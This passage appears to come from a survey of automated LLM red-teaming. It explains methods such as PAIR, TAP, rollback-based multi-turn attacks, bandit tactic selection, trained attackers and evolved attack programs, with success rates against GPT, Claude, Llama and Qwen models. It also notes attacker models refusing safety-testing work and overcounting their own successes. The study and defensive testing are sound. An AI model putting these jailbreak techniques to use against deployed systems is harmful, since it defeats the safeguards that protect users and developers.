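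In the password test, the attacker might ask about the password's length in one branch and ask the target to check a guess in another. When the attacker extends the first branch, the attacker's context holds only that branch's history, which helps keep the two branches different. The filter removes any variation that only requests advice on choosing a strong password.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared both methods on 50 goals, with the same attacker (Vicuna) and judge (GPT-4). The message counts are averages over all goals, including those the attacker never achieved.

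| Target | TAP success | TAP messages | PAIR success | PAIR messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

On GPT-4 Turbo, removing the off-topic filter lowered TAP's success rate from 84% to 72% and more than doubled the number of messages. Removing the branches lowered the success rate to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the unbranched search 40 times per goal to compensate. Branching gives the program more candidates to choose from and gives each candidate a different history, but this ablation doesn't separate their effects.

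Keeping more history in the attacker's context did not always help. After one off-topic prompt, the attacker was much more likely to write another. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that leaving off-topic prompts in the context leads to more of them. The pattern could also arise because some goals are more likely than others to lead to off-topic prompts.

### Learning from failed attempts

In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) used stronger attackers and gave them a fuller record of their failures. The attackers were commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, which the researchers first had to persuade to help with safety testing. Each cycle begins with planning, when the attacker receives the goal and a general strategy. It then talks to the target. In a debriefing afterwards, it reads the judge's report and writes down how it could improve.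 If the attack failed, the whole cycle stays in its context. By the fourth cycle of the password test, the attacker would have the plans, transcripts and debriefings from three failed conversations to work from.

The main targets were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 200 goals from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The attacker had up to ten cycles with a strategy it chose, then up to ten with each of eight strategies written by human red-teamers. With six messages per conversation, that allows 540 messages per goal, six times PAIR's maximum, though some attackers used shorter conversations. GPT-4o judged the attacks during the search, and o3 checked the apparent successes afterwards, using different instructions that no attacker had access to. Sonnet 3.7 succeeded on 97.5% of goals against GPT-4o. The best result against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 60.5%, with o3 as the attacker.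 The researchers chose some settings by testing on 50 of the same goals with GPT-4o as the target, which may have slightly raised the 97.5% figure.

No attacker found a useful attack on GPT-4o in the first cycle. Success built up over later cycles, faster for reasoning models, and levelled off after about ten. First cycles hardly ever worked, and an attacker whose context is wiped after every cycle is always on its first cycle, so this is fairly good evidence that the record of failures helped. The rise in success alone would not prove this, because more cycles also mean more tries. The first-cycle failures contrast with PAIR's early successes on Vicuna, perhaps because GPT-4o is much harder to attack with an opening prompt.

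*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) argues that attackers should remember their mistakes, and tests this directly by comparing two versions of an attacker. When the judge rejects a message, the program deletes that exchange from the contexts of both the attacker and the target. One version of the attacker then receives the judge's explanation of the rejection, and the other receives nothing. Both versions have the same judge, random seeds and query budget.

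Even a very small record of earlier prompts can help if it includes a failure. In *Be a Multitude to Itself* (2025), by Li, Wang and colleagues, the attacker never reads the target's replies. It sees only a sensitive topic, one earlier prompt that scored well, one that scored poorly, and a piece of literary text to add variety. The target answers each new prompt, the judge scores the answer from 0 to 10, and the program adds the prompt to the pool from which it picks the next pair of examples. In the password test, the pair might be the question about length and the outright demand.

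GPT-3.5 was both the attacker and the judge, and people reviewed the middling scores. The search began with 12 prompts and produced 240 more for each target, 30 on each of eight topics. Of the new prompts, 80% succeeded against GPT-3.5, and an average of 67% succeeded across a group of targets that also included Llama, Vicuna and Qwen models. These figures are shares of prompts, so they can't be compared with the per-goal rates for PAIR and TAP.

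The ablation on GPT-3.5 separates the effect of the poor example from that of having two examples. 80% of prompts succeeded with one good and one poor example, compared with 68% with two good examples and 63% with a single good example. The prompts also resembled one another more with two good examples. The poor example seems to help the attacker identify what made the good one work. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because removing both the poor example and the literary text gave 69%, which is higher than the result of removing the poor example alone.

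### What the target remembers

A multi-turn attack spreads the request over several messages, so the target also has a conversation history. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) classifies methods by which side receives the earlier exchanges as input. Only the attacker receives them in PAIR and TAP, while both the attacker and the target do in X-Teaming.

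*X-Teaming* (2025) divides the attack among several roles. A planner drafts ten plans at a time, and an attacker carries out a plan over up to seven messages by default. If the judge's score falls between steps, an optimiser rewrites the latest message. The planner can also extend a plan after reading the conversation so far. But a failed message may remain in the conversation along with the target's refusal, which can make the target more guarded afterwards.

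*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) puts X-Teaming under the control of a supervising model, DeepSeek V3.2, which can roll the conversation back. A rollback deletes the failed exchange from the target's history, but the attacker's side can still use what it learned. In the password test, the target would receive the question about length without the request it had just refused in its history.

The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and the test used 200 HarmBench goals. Each attack had seven turns, with up to three retries per turn. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. X-Teaming succeeded on 65.0% of goals in its original form and 76.0% under AJAR. The AJAR version succeeded on 47 goals that the original missed, while the reverse happened on 25. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur a little over 1% of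 the time.

Of the 47 goals that only AJAR reached, 36 involved at least one rollback before the success. This fits Dou and Yang's view that rollback is the main benefit, but they did not test AJAR without rollback. The supervising model also decides when to retry or change course, and better decisions could account for some of the gain. Two other multi-turn attacks improved less under AJAR. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, and ActorAttack, which organises its questions around different characters, rose from 46.5% to 51.0%.

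When the target had access to software tools, X-Teaming's success under AJAR fell from 76.0% to 55.5% and Crescendo's from 91.0% to 78.0%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%. Dou and Yang suggest that tool calls and their results fill the conversation and interrupt attacks that depend on a gradual build-up. A tester who measures X-Teaming only in a chat without tools could therefore overestimate how well it works against an agent.

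### Tests built from the application

Context can also describe the application that the target serves. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built prompt injections for six kinds of assistant, covering shopping, travel, films, stocks, Covid-19 and Python programming. They started with a few dozen ordinary questions for each, had GPT-4o write more, and combined the questions with instructions that the assistant should not follow. An injection for the travel assistant therefore begins like a normal travel question.

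The targets were detectors, programs that screen prompts before they reach an assistant. Kholkar and Ahuja ran each prompt through each detector once, and the generator did not adjust to the results, so CAPTURE adapts to the application but not to the target. Every prompt has a label from the start, so CAPTURE needs no judge to read replies. They measured how many attacks a detector missed and how many harmless prompts it flagged.

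Several detectors did badly. PromptGuard caught every attack but also flagged nearly all the harmless prompts in five of the six domains. In those five domains, InjecGuard missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts. This is probably because GPT-4o had rewritten the attacks to avoid common trigger words, while the harmless prompts contained such words on purpose. A detector that relies on those words would get both groups wrong.

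This also makes the role of context hard to measure. The attacks differ from older ones in their setting and their lack of trigger words, and no ablation separates the two. InjecGuard missed only 36% of attacks on the Python assistant, so the domain matters for some detectors. Kholkar and Ahuja also tested GPT-4o as a detector, and it missed between 7% and 16% of attacks, but it may have had an advantage in recognising its own text.

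### Where these attackers fall short

The attacker model may refuse to write attacks, or may write poor ones. In PAIR's tests on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 was the least successful of three attackers, with a 69% success rate, and Chao and colleagues suspect that its safety training was one reason. Kritz and colleagues had to add a message to restart attackers that agreed to help and then backed out, and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still went back to refusing. DeepSeek-R1 mistook its task for answering the harmful request itself. GPT-4o complied but wrote weak prompts. Because a low success rate can come from a reluctant or incapable attacker, a tester should read some of the transcripts before concluding that the target resisted the attacks.

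An attacker can also reach a high success rate with a narrow range of tactics. Chao and colleagues gave PAIR three sets of instructions, built around role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role-play alone was enough for 82 of the 88 goals that PAIR reached on Vicuna. Training the attacker may narrow the range further. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that reinforcement learning made an attacker more successful but its prompts less varied.

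A judge's mistakes do more damage in a search than in a single test, because the search stops as soon as the judge reports a success. Chao and colleagues checked six judges against human labels on 100 replies. GPT-4 matched the human labels most often but flagged 16% of the failures as successes. The researchers chose Llama Guard because it flagged only 7%, although it missed 47% of the real successes. If mistakes were independent, a 7% false-alarm rate would still give about an 89% chance of at least one false success in 30 failed attempts. In practice, a judge will rarely mistake a plain refusal for a success, but the risk grows with the query budget.

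TAP led PAIR by 40 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 judged the replies, but by only 18 points when the researchers labelled the replies themselves. When Kritz and colleagues let attackers judge their own success, the attackers also counted many failed attacks as successes. A second judge that the attacker cannot see removes some of these errors, provided it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

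Finally, these attackers soon lose most of what they learn. PAIR's parallel exchanges do not share their histories, and neither do TAP's branches. Kritz and colleagues clear the record of failed cycles whenever the attacker moves to a new strategy. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), an X-Teaming attack that fails on its last turn starts again from the first turn with a different strategy. Keeping everything can also cause problems, because when Kritz and colleagues lengthened the conversations, attackers gradually lost track of the goal and began to talk about other things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with six messages per conversation and Gemini 1.5 Pro with three.

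*RedCoder* (2025), an attacker aimed at models that write code, saves short lessons instead of the full history. When a successful conversation follows a failed one, another model compares the two and summarises what changed. RedCoder stores the summary with the exchanges from the successful conversation, so the lesson remains available after the attacker's context is cleared.

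## Adaptive Instruction Composition and other attackers that learn from results

PAIR and similar attackers learn about a target through text in their context, and lose most of what they learned when someone clears it. Results last longer if a program uses them to change something outside the context, such as the choice of instructions the attacker model receives, the attacker's weights, or the program that runs the attack. In each case, what the attacker has learned describes the target it practised on, so someone has to decide what to do with it when the developer releases a new version of that target.

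### Random combinations from a library of tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a large library of jailbreak tactics and a simple way of using it. The researchers searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, for prompts that had drawn harmful answers. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then had GPT-4 search all of the nearly 17,000 prompts for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 found about 105,000 examples, which fell into roughly 5,700 groups. Each tactic is a short description of an approach, such as placing a request in a fictional scene, rather than a finished prompt.

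WildTeaming picks a few tactics at random and has an attacker model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two filters discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or become harmless. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of 159 goals and PAIR on 78.6%. WildTeaming was clearly better at finding several different prompts for the same goal. But because it picks tactics at random, its later attempts don't benefit from the results of earlier ones.

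Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, replaced the random draw with a program that learns from results. They took 50,500 plain requests as goals and 13,311 tactics from the WildTeaming data. This gives about 670 million ways to pair a goal with one tactic, and more than 8 trillion ways to combine a goal with two tactics. A test run has only 10,000 attempts, so the program has to predict how well combinations will work before trying them.

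### How the program chooses

The part that makes these predictions is a contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must choose between the best one so far and others that might turn out better. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines the contextual version. In each round, the program receives a list of numbers describing each option, picks one option, and learns only that option's reward. It tries to maximize its total reward over all the rounds. Researchers call the list of numbers a context, but "features" avoids confusion with the text that an attacker model reads.

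Each round of Adaptive Instruction Composition starts with 500 random combinations of a goal and one or more tactics. An embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that similar meanings end up close together, turns each goal and tactic into 768 numbers. The program compresses these to ten. A combination with one tactic therefore has 20 features. A small neural network, with 2,201 weights, predicts the reward μ for each combination from its features. The program also calculates an uncertainty for each prediction:

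σ² = λ × gᵀU⁻¹g.

g measures how much the prediction depends on each of the network's weights, and U is a record of the combinations the program has tried. The uncertainty is large when the program has tried few similar combinations. The tester sets λ, which controls how quickly the uncertainty shrinks.

The program chooses a combination by Thompson sampling. For each combination, it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then takes the one with the highest draw. It therefore sometimes picks a combination with a mediocre prediction but high uncertainty, which lets it learn more about that combination.

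The attacker model, Mixtral 8x7B, then writes a prompt from the chosen goal and tactic. The target answers, and the judge, Llama Guard 2, returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The program then adds ggᵀ to U. It also adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the verdicts so far, with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights.

The reward counts only success, although Zymet and colleagues describe the method as optimising success and diversity together. Variety comes from the random choice of 500 candidates, λ, and a rule that blocks any exact combination that has already succeeded.

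### Three rounds with two tactics

A simplified version shows what λ does. Suppose the tester of the bakery assistant has two tactics, a quiz and a question about local history. The program keeps a separate score for each tactic, without a network:

estimate = successes ÷ (tries + λ)

spread = √(λ ÷ (tries + λ))

The spread is the standard deviation of the random draw. The goal in the first two rounds is to get the assistant to name a rival. After a success in the second round, the program blocks that combination, and the third round has a new goal, the promise of a free cake. With λ = 1, the rounds might go like this:

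| Round | Quiz: estimate ± spread | Quiz: draw | History: estimate ± spread | History: draw | Choice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.8 | History | 0 |
| 2 | 0.00 ± 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.00 ± 0.71 | −0.2 | Quiz | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 0.6 | 0.00 ± 0.71 | 0.1 | Quiz | 0 |

Before the third round, the quiz has succeeded in its only try and local history has failed once. The quiz has a 69% chance of getting the higher draw, so local history still has a reasonable chance of another try. After the quiz fails in round three, its estimate drops to 0.33 and its spread to 0.58.

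With λ = 0.01, the same two results would give the quiz an estimate of 0.99 and both tactics a spread of only 0.10. The program would then choose the quiz almost every time because of a single success. A low λ lets the program exploit a real weakness quickly, but can also make it neglect a good tactic that failed once by chance.

In the full method, the network also carries results over to similar texts, so a success with the quiz would raise its predictions for riddles and trivia games the program had never tried.

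### Results against random combination

Zymet and colleagues compared their method with random combination on three open-weight models, using one tactic per prompt and 10,000 attempts per run. They tried a high λ of 1 and a low λ, which was 0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for the two Llama models. The table gives each method's per-attempt ASR and the number of goals on which it succeeded at least once.

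| Target | Random: ASR | Random: goals | High λ: ASR | High λ: goals | Low λ: ASR | Low λ: goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 2,408 | 36.3% | 3,021 | 56.7% | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 864 | 15.5% | 1,321 | 45.0% | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 1,763 | 24.7% | 2,240 | 55.8% | 1,900 |

On Llama-3-70B, the low λ produced five times as many successes as random combination but covered only 22% more goals, because the attacker kept returning to the same requests with new tactics. The high λ produced about a third as many successes as the low one but covered more goals. A tester who wants a broad list of faults would do better with the high λ, even though its ASR is much lower. Using three tactics per prompt eased this trade-off. With that setting on Llama-3.3-70B, a low λ succeeded on 2,725 goals, compared with 1,709 for random combination.

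The random baseline is a little weaker than the original WildTeaming. Zymet and colleagues left the filter for harmless rewrites out of both methods because WildTeaming's developers had built the filter's classifier in-house.

The judge is a bigger concern. With the low λ, successes against Llama-3-70B concentrated on medical and health topics. The model may be weaker there, or Llama Guard 2 may label answers on those topics unsafe more readily. A bandit that learns from the judge's verdicts will exploit either one. Some of the goals are also doubtful. One is to get details of a well-known investor's Bitcoin portfolio, and it isn't clear that providing them would do any harm.

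The researchers also tested the method on HarmBench with a different judge. They trained a low-λ bandit on the WildTeaming data, stopped its learning, and gave it 400 new goals with up to 150 attempts each. It succeeded on all of them against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own collection of tactics, had scored 97.6% and 67.2% in an earlier study with the same limit on attempts. PAIR had scored 52.5% and 21.5%.

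This comparison leaves out random combination, so it doesn't show how much the learning contributed. At random combination's 8.8% success rate on Llama-3-70B, 25 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and HarmBench has different goals, but a budget of 150 attempts could still account for much of the 93.4%.

One ablation replaced the SBERT embedding model with BERT, which lacks SBERT's contrastive pretraining to place sentences with similar meanings close together and others far apart. With BERT, the bandit learned more slowly on Mistral-7B and ended with a lower success rate. This makes sense because a result can only inform predictions about similar tactics if their features are also similar. The bandit also learned more slowly with 50 numbers per text than with ten, probably because the network had more weights to fit from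 the same few results.

### Moving the bandit to another target

Zymet and colleagues also ran bandits trained on one model against another for 5,000 attempts without retraining. The low-λ bandit trained on Mistral-7B succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama-3-70B. That is nearly three times the rate for random combination, but well below the 45.0% for a bandit trained on Llama-3-70B itself. The bandit trained on Llama-3-70B did almost as well on Mistral-7B as one trained on Mistral-7B itself, succeeding 55.5% of the time compared with 56.7%.

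The rates for bandits trained on the same target include their early attempts, when they had learned little, while the transferred bandits had finished training. Retraining therefore probably raises the rate by more than these figures show. This could also explain why, with the high λ, the bandit trained on Mistral-7B scored 18.4% on Llama-3-70B, while the one trained on Llama-3-70B itself scored only 15.5%.

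The drop from 45.0% to 25.4% matters to testers because, if Llama-3-70B had been an update of Mistral-7B, anyone still using the old bandit would have missed much of what a retrained one could find. The researchers did not test the more realistic move from Llama-3-70B to Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B was easier to attack than Llama-3-70B with all three methods in the table, so a tester would have had to retrain on it to learn how weak it was.

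### The age of the library

The bandit adapts its selection to the target, but the tactics come from people's conversations with chatbots before mid-2024. Mixtral can reword and combine tactics, but the method doesn't add new ones to the library. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that AutoDAN-Turbo has an advantage here because it can discover tactics from scratch.

Like other public attack sets, the library can also end up in a model's training data. *WildTeaming at Scale* released 262,000 prompts and responses, built with these tactics, to train models. Against a model trained on them, the bandit would find whatever weaknesses remained among these tactics, but a low success rate would be weak evidence that the model resists tactics invented later.

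The library is also a poor fit for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. These agents work with untrusted files and commands (Mao, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Agent Hacks Agent*). Zymet and colleagues suggest extending their method to agents but have not tested this.

A tester can add new tactics fairly easily, because the network scores any text from its features. The harder part is finding them.

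### Training a separate attacker for each target

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained the attacker by updating its weights. They tested two defences that train a model to treat a disguised or tampered prompt like the plain version. BCT trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, while ACT trains it to have the same internal activity for both just before it starts to answer.

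For prompt injection, the attacker was a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It wrote text to append to a document so that the target would begin its reply with a particular word. The attacker wrote 16 versions at a time for each document, and reinforcement learning trained it to write more like the highest-scoring ones. The reward depended mostly on whether the target produced the word, with a small bonus if the target also completed the user's task.

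Shah and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch for every combination of target and defence, using about 19,200 attempts each time. They then gave each attacker eight attempts on each of 108 documents it had not trained on. The fixed test used the same goal and four standard injection templates. The table shows three of the five targets.

| Target | ACT: fixed attacks | ACT: trained attacker | BCT: fixed attacks | BCT: trained attacker |
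|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |

The fixed-attack figures are per-attempt rates, while the others are the share of documents broken by at least one of eight attempts, so some of the difference comes from the extra attempts. But on Qwen3-8B with BCT, eight independent attempts at the fixed-attack rate of 2.5% would break only about 18% of documents, far below 94.4%, so most of that difference must come from better attacks.

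On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT does better against the fixed attacks, while ACT does better against the trained attacker. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that ACT holds up better against attackers that adapt. But the trained attacker's score may understate how vulnerable the ACT version is, because the attacker had not learned to do better than a short list of known attacks. The four templates succeeded in 39.3% of attempts on the ACT version, so together they must have broken at least 39.3% of documents. The trained attacker broke 37.0% with twice as many tries.

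The jailbreak tests used a larger attacker, Qwen2.5-7B, which also read the target's earlier replies. It trained on 15 goals with about 1,800 attempts and then had up to 40 attempts on each new goal. Against GPT-OSS-20B with neither defence, stored jailbreaks succeeded on 12.2% of goals and the trained attacker on 94%. Against Qwen3-8B with ACT, both had a 0% success rate. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the trained attacker did worse than the stored jailbreaks, with a success rate of 36% compared with 51%.

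Giving every attacker the same amount of training makes the comparison between defences fairer, but these reversals show its limits. For the injection tests, Shah and colleagues set that amount based on when attackers stopped improving against undefended models. A defended model gives an attacker fewer early successes to learn from, so it may take longer to break. A low score could mean that the defence works, or that it slows the attacker's learning so much that training ends too soon. Longer runs against the most robust versions would help distinguish these explanations.

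Adding a defence to a model is a kind of update, so this study could also have measured how much less effective a frozen attacker becomes when its target is updated. The researchers don't report running the attacker trained on the undefended model against the defended one, which this would require. They do mention that their attackers don't seem to transfer easily to leading commercial models.

### Evolving the attack program

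PAIR and TAP follow a procedure that people designed, including how many branches to explore and what to do after a refusal. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) instead has GPT-5 write the procedure as a computer program, then use the program's test results to write a better one.

The search begins with two programs written by human researchers. In each generation, GPT-5 reads the existing programs and their success rates and writes three new ones. Each new program runs on 16 goals. The best one then runs on 50 and joins the collection. Later programs can also consult a record of prompts that failed. After ten generations, the researchers keep the best program. The attacker model that writes the prompts, Mixtral or Qwen3-8B, never changes.

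The best programs succeeded on 96% of HarmBench goals against Llama-2-7B, 98% against Llama-3-8B and 100% against Qwen3-8B. Human reviewers checked 151 of the replies that the judge had counted as successes and rejected about 13. A stricter scoring method that also rates answer quality gave an average of 0.58 out of 1 on Llama-2-7B, so many of the successes were probably partial.

Yuan and colleagues present evolutionary search as a way to keep pace with rapidly changing models. They evolved programs against Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and Qwen3-8B, from 2025. Their main evidence comes from running the finished programs unchanged on newer commercial models, without running the search on those models. This measures how well fixed programs work on new models.

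The program from Llama-2-7B succeeded on all goals against GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its success rate was lower on Anthropic's models, at 60% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Another study reported rates of 67.9% and 47.5% for X-Teaming on the same two models.

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are the closest thing in the results to a model before and after an update:

| Program evolved on | GPT-5.1: success | GPT-5.1: queries per success | GPT-5.2: success | GPT-5.2: queries per success |
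|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 94 | 88% | 221 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 52 | 44% | 85 |

Both programs became less successful and needed more queries. PAIR's success rate fell further over the same update, from 72.5% to 38.5%, so the program from Llama-2-7B held up comparatively well. But that program was frozen, and only a new search against GPT-5.2 could show whether evolution would recover the lost performance.

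Such a search might also run short of new ideas. When the researchers removed the stronger of the two human-written programs from the starting collection, progress stopped after the second generation. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the programs instead of GPT-5, the search made only marginal gains. The evolved programs also resembled one another. Attack templates and the same methods of recombining prompts appeared in all ten generations against Llama-2-7B. Yuan and colleagues think this is because GPT-5 learned from published research on jailbreaks. AgenticRed can combine known techniques in new ways, but its main source of ideas, like the tactic library, only goes up to a certain date.

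### What an update costs

A tester who wants to learn a new target from the beginning has to repeat very different amounts of work:

| Method | What the tester repeats | Reported size of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | Training the small network | 10,000 attempts; 100–120 GPU-hours for a target with 70 billion parameters |
| Separate attacker, prompt injection | Training a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker | About 19,200 attempts |
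| Separate attacker, jailbreaks | Training a 7-billion-parameter attacker | About 1,800 attempts |
| AgenticRed | Ten generations of programs | About 360 GPU-hours, or $500 to $1,000 |

PAIR needs no retraining, so it can start on a new target immediately. Nearly all of the bandit's computing time goes to running the attacker, target and judge, rather than to learning. When the target is a commercial model, the tester pays for thousands of messages instead of the hardware to run it, and the developer may notice the messages and block the account.

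Reusing old learning avoids these drawbacks but has others. A transferred bandit may miss weaknesses, as it did on Llama-3-70B. An old AgenticRed program can partly compensate for not having been developed against the new target by sending more messages, but this offsets some of the saving.

Briefly retraining the old attacker on the new target might take fewer resources. None of the three projects tested this, though GPT-Red, a later system, trains an attacker alongside its targets. The bandit would need a change first, because it fits its predictions to every result since the start of the run, and its uncertainty about familiar combinations only shrinks. After 10,000 attempts on the old version, it would still predict success for tactics that the update had blocked and be slow to retry ones that the update had made effective. The tester would have to discard or discount the old results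 and raise the uncertainty again.

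## Six hundred attacker–target pairs and the capability gap

Every method so far, from PAIR to the evolved programs, needs a language model to write the prompts, so a tester has to decide which model to use and when to replace it. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tried to predict an attacker's success from its general ability and the target's. They tested more than 600 attacker–target pairs with four attack methods, including PAIR and Crescendo. The first version of the paper, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered more than 500 pairs. The title changed in the second version, from February 2026.

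### How the study compared attackers

Many models refuse to write attacks, even for safety testing. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that only models from the Qwen3 family complied with attack requests across the full range of goals. Other models often refused, and the attacks they completed were usually weak. Comparing such models without modification would confuse attack skill with the tendency to refuse, so Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their open-weight attackers to stop refusing. Their results therefore describe how well a model can attack once it no longer refuses.

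They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question. An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose roughly linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The correlation was strong, reported as above 0.88 in the paper's introduction and above 0.84 in a later section.

For a fixed target, success followed an S-shaped curve. Weak attackers nearly always failed and strong ones usually succeeded, with the steepest change in between. The position on the curve depends on the capability gap, which Panfilov and colleagues define as

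gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of right answers for each wrong one, so it is 4 for a model that scores 80%. The gap is zero when both models have the same score and negative when the target scores higher. Logits also give more weight to differences near the top of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as one from 50% to 55%.

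The curve is

predicted success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(k × gap + b)),

where k sets how steep the curve is and b sets the success rate for an evenly matched pair. For their forecasts, the researchers use k = 1.73 and b = −0.79 as typical values.

Suppose an attacker scores 60% on MMLU-Pro and its target scores 50%. The developer then replaces the target with a model that scores 80%. Later, the tester switches to an attacker that also scores 80%.

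| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% (older target) | 0.41 | 48% |
| 60% | 80% (newer target) | −0.98 | 8% |
| 80% | 80% (newer target) | 0.00 | 31% |

In the first row, the attacker gets 1.5 answers right for each wrong one and the target gets one, so the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −0.09, which the curve converts to 48%. Even the stronger attacker doesn't get back to 48%, which would take six right answers for each wrong one, a score of about 86%.

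### The forecast for attackers that stay the same

If the formula holds, an attacker of fixed ability becomes less effective as targets become more capable. That would apply to a frozen attacker model, and Panfilov and colleagues extend it to people. They set human ability at an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The formula then gives a human red-teamer a 49% success rate against a target that scores 85%, 30% against one that scores 90%, and 11% against one that scores 95%.

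By the same reasoning, a model that stays in service becomes easier to break as attackers improve, even though nobody has changed it.

However, the S-shaped curves alone don't support the forecast. Each curve comes from many attackers and a single target. Because the target's score is the same at every point, it can only shift the curve sideways, and a different b would produce the same shift. A good fit is therefore evidence that better attackers do better against that target. Predicting how one attacker will do against better targets also requires b to stay about the same from target to target.

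The paper's detailed results raise doubts about this forecast, which uses a b of −0.79. Most of the targets have a positive b when fitted individually, which means that an evenly matched attacker succeeds more than half the time, rather than the 31% that −0.79 implies. With a b of 0.5, for example, the human success rate against a target that scores 95% would be 30% instead of 11%. Success would still fall as targets improved, but people would remain useful attackers for longer.

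The curves also fit poorly for o3, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were advanced reasoning models when the study first appeared, so they are probably a better guide to future targets than the older models. Attackers may have succeeded too rarely against them to reveal the shape of the curve, or the models' safeguards may respond to something MMLU-Pro doesn't measure.

### Benchmark scores and attacking skill

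Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with scores on the exam's social-science questions, although an exam in subjects such as law and chemistry is not an obvious test of attacking skill. The correlation may mean that knowing how people persuade one another helps a model persuade a target.

Among models that nobody has fine-tuned to attack, general ability can be a poor guide to how well a model jailbreaks others. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models the same instructions and had each try to get nine targets to fulfil 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations. DeepSeek-R1 drew a response with the highest harm score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%. Qwen3 235B, also large and capable, did so on only 13%.

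Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target before using them. It also confused its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. Fine-tuning might have fixed some of this, so the result doesn't contradict the trend among attackers that no longer refuse. But a tester who picks an ordinary model by its MMLU-Pro score could easily pick a bad attacker.

Training an attacker is a bigger problem for the formula because it can improve attacking skill without a similar rise in general ability. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small open-weight model to talk a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, into misusing its software tools. A program checked whether the target had made the forbidden tool calls, so success did not depend on a judge's opinion. On extremely difficult tasks held out from training, the attacker's success rate rose from 1.7% before training to 67.0% afterwards.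 The trained attacker also succeeded 56.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been a target in training. It mostly used short texts that resembled instructions instead of long persuasive conversations, so skill at persuasion is not the only way to succeed.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training one attacker, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. A strong target refuses nearly every early prompt, so the attacker has almost no successes to learn from. One method, the curriculum, starts with a weakened copy of the target and restores its refusals in steps. Another, PRBO, uses a weakened copy to estimate how close a prompt is to working on the real target. The table shows average success per attempt on 39 goals not used in training.

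| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training against the target | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |

For each target, the attacker in all three rows started as the same model, apart from light fine-tuning before the direct training to stop it refusing. The capability gap at the start was therefore practically the same, yet success against Gemma varied more than eightfold. Two of the three direct training runs against Gemma had almost no success. When Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of several especially hard goals, the curriculum's average success against Gemma without reasoning ranged from under 1% to 50% across goals.

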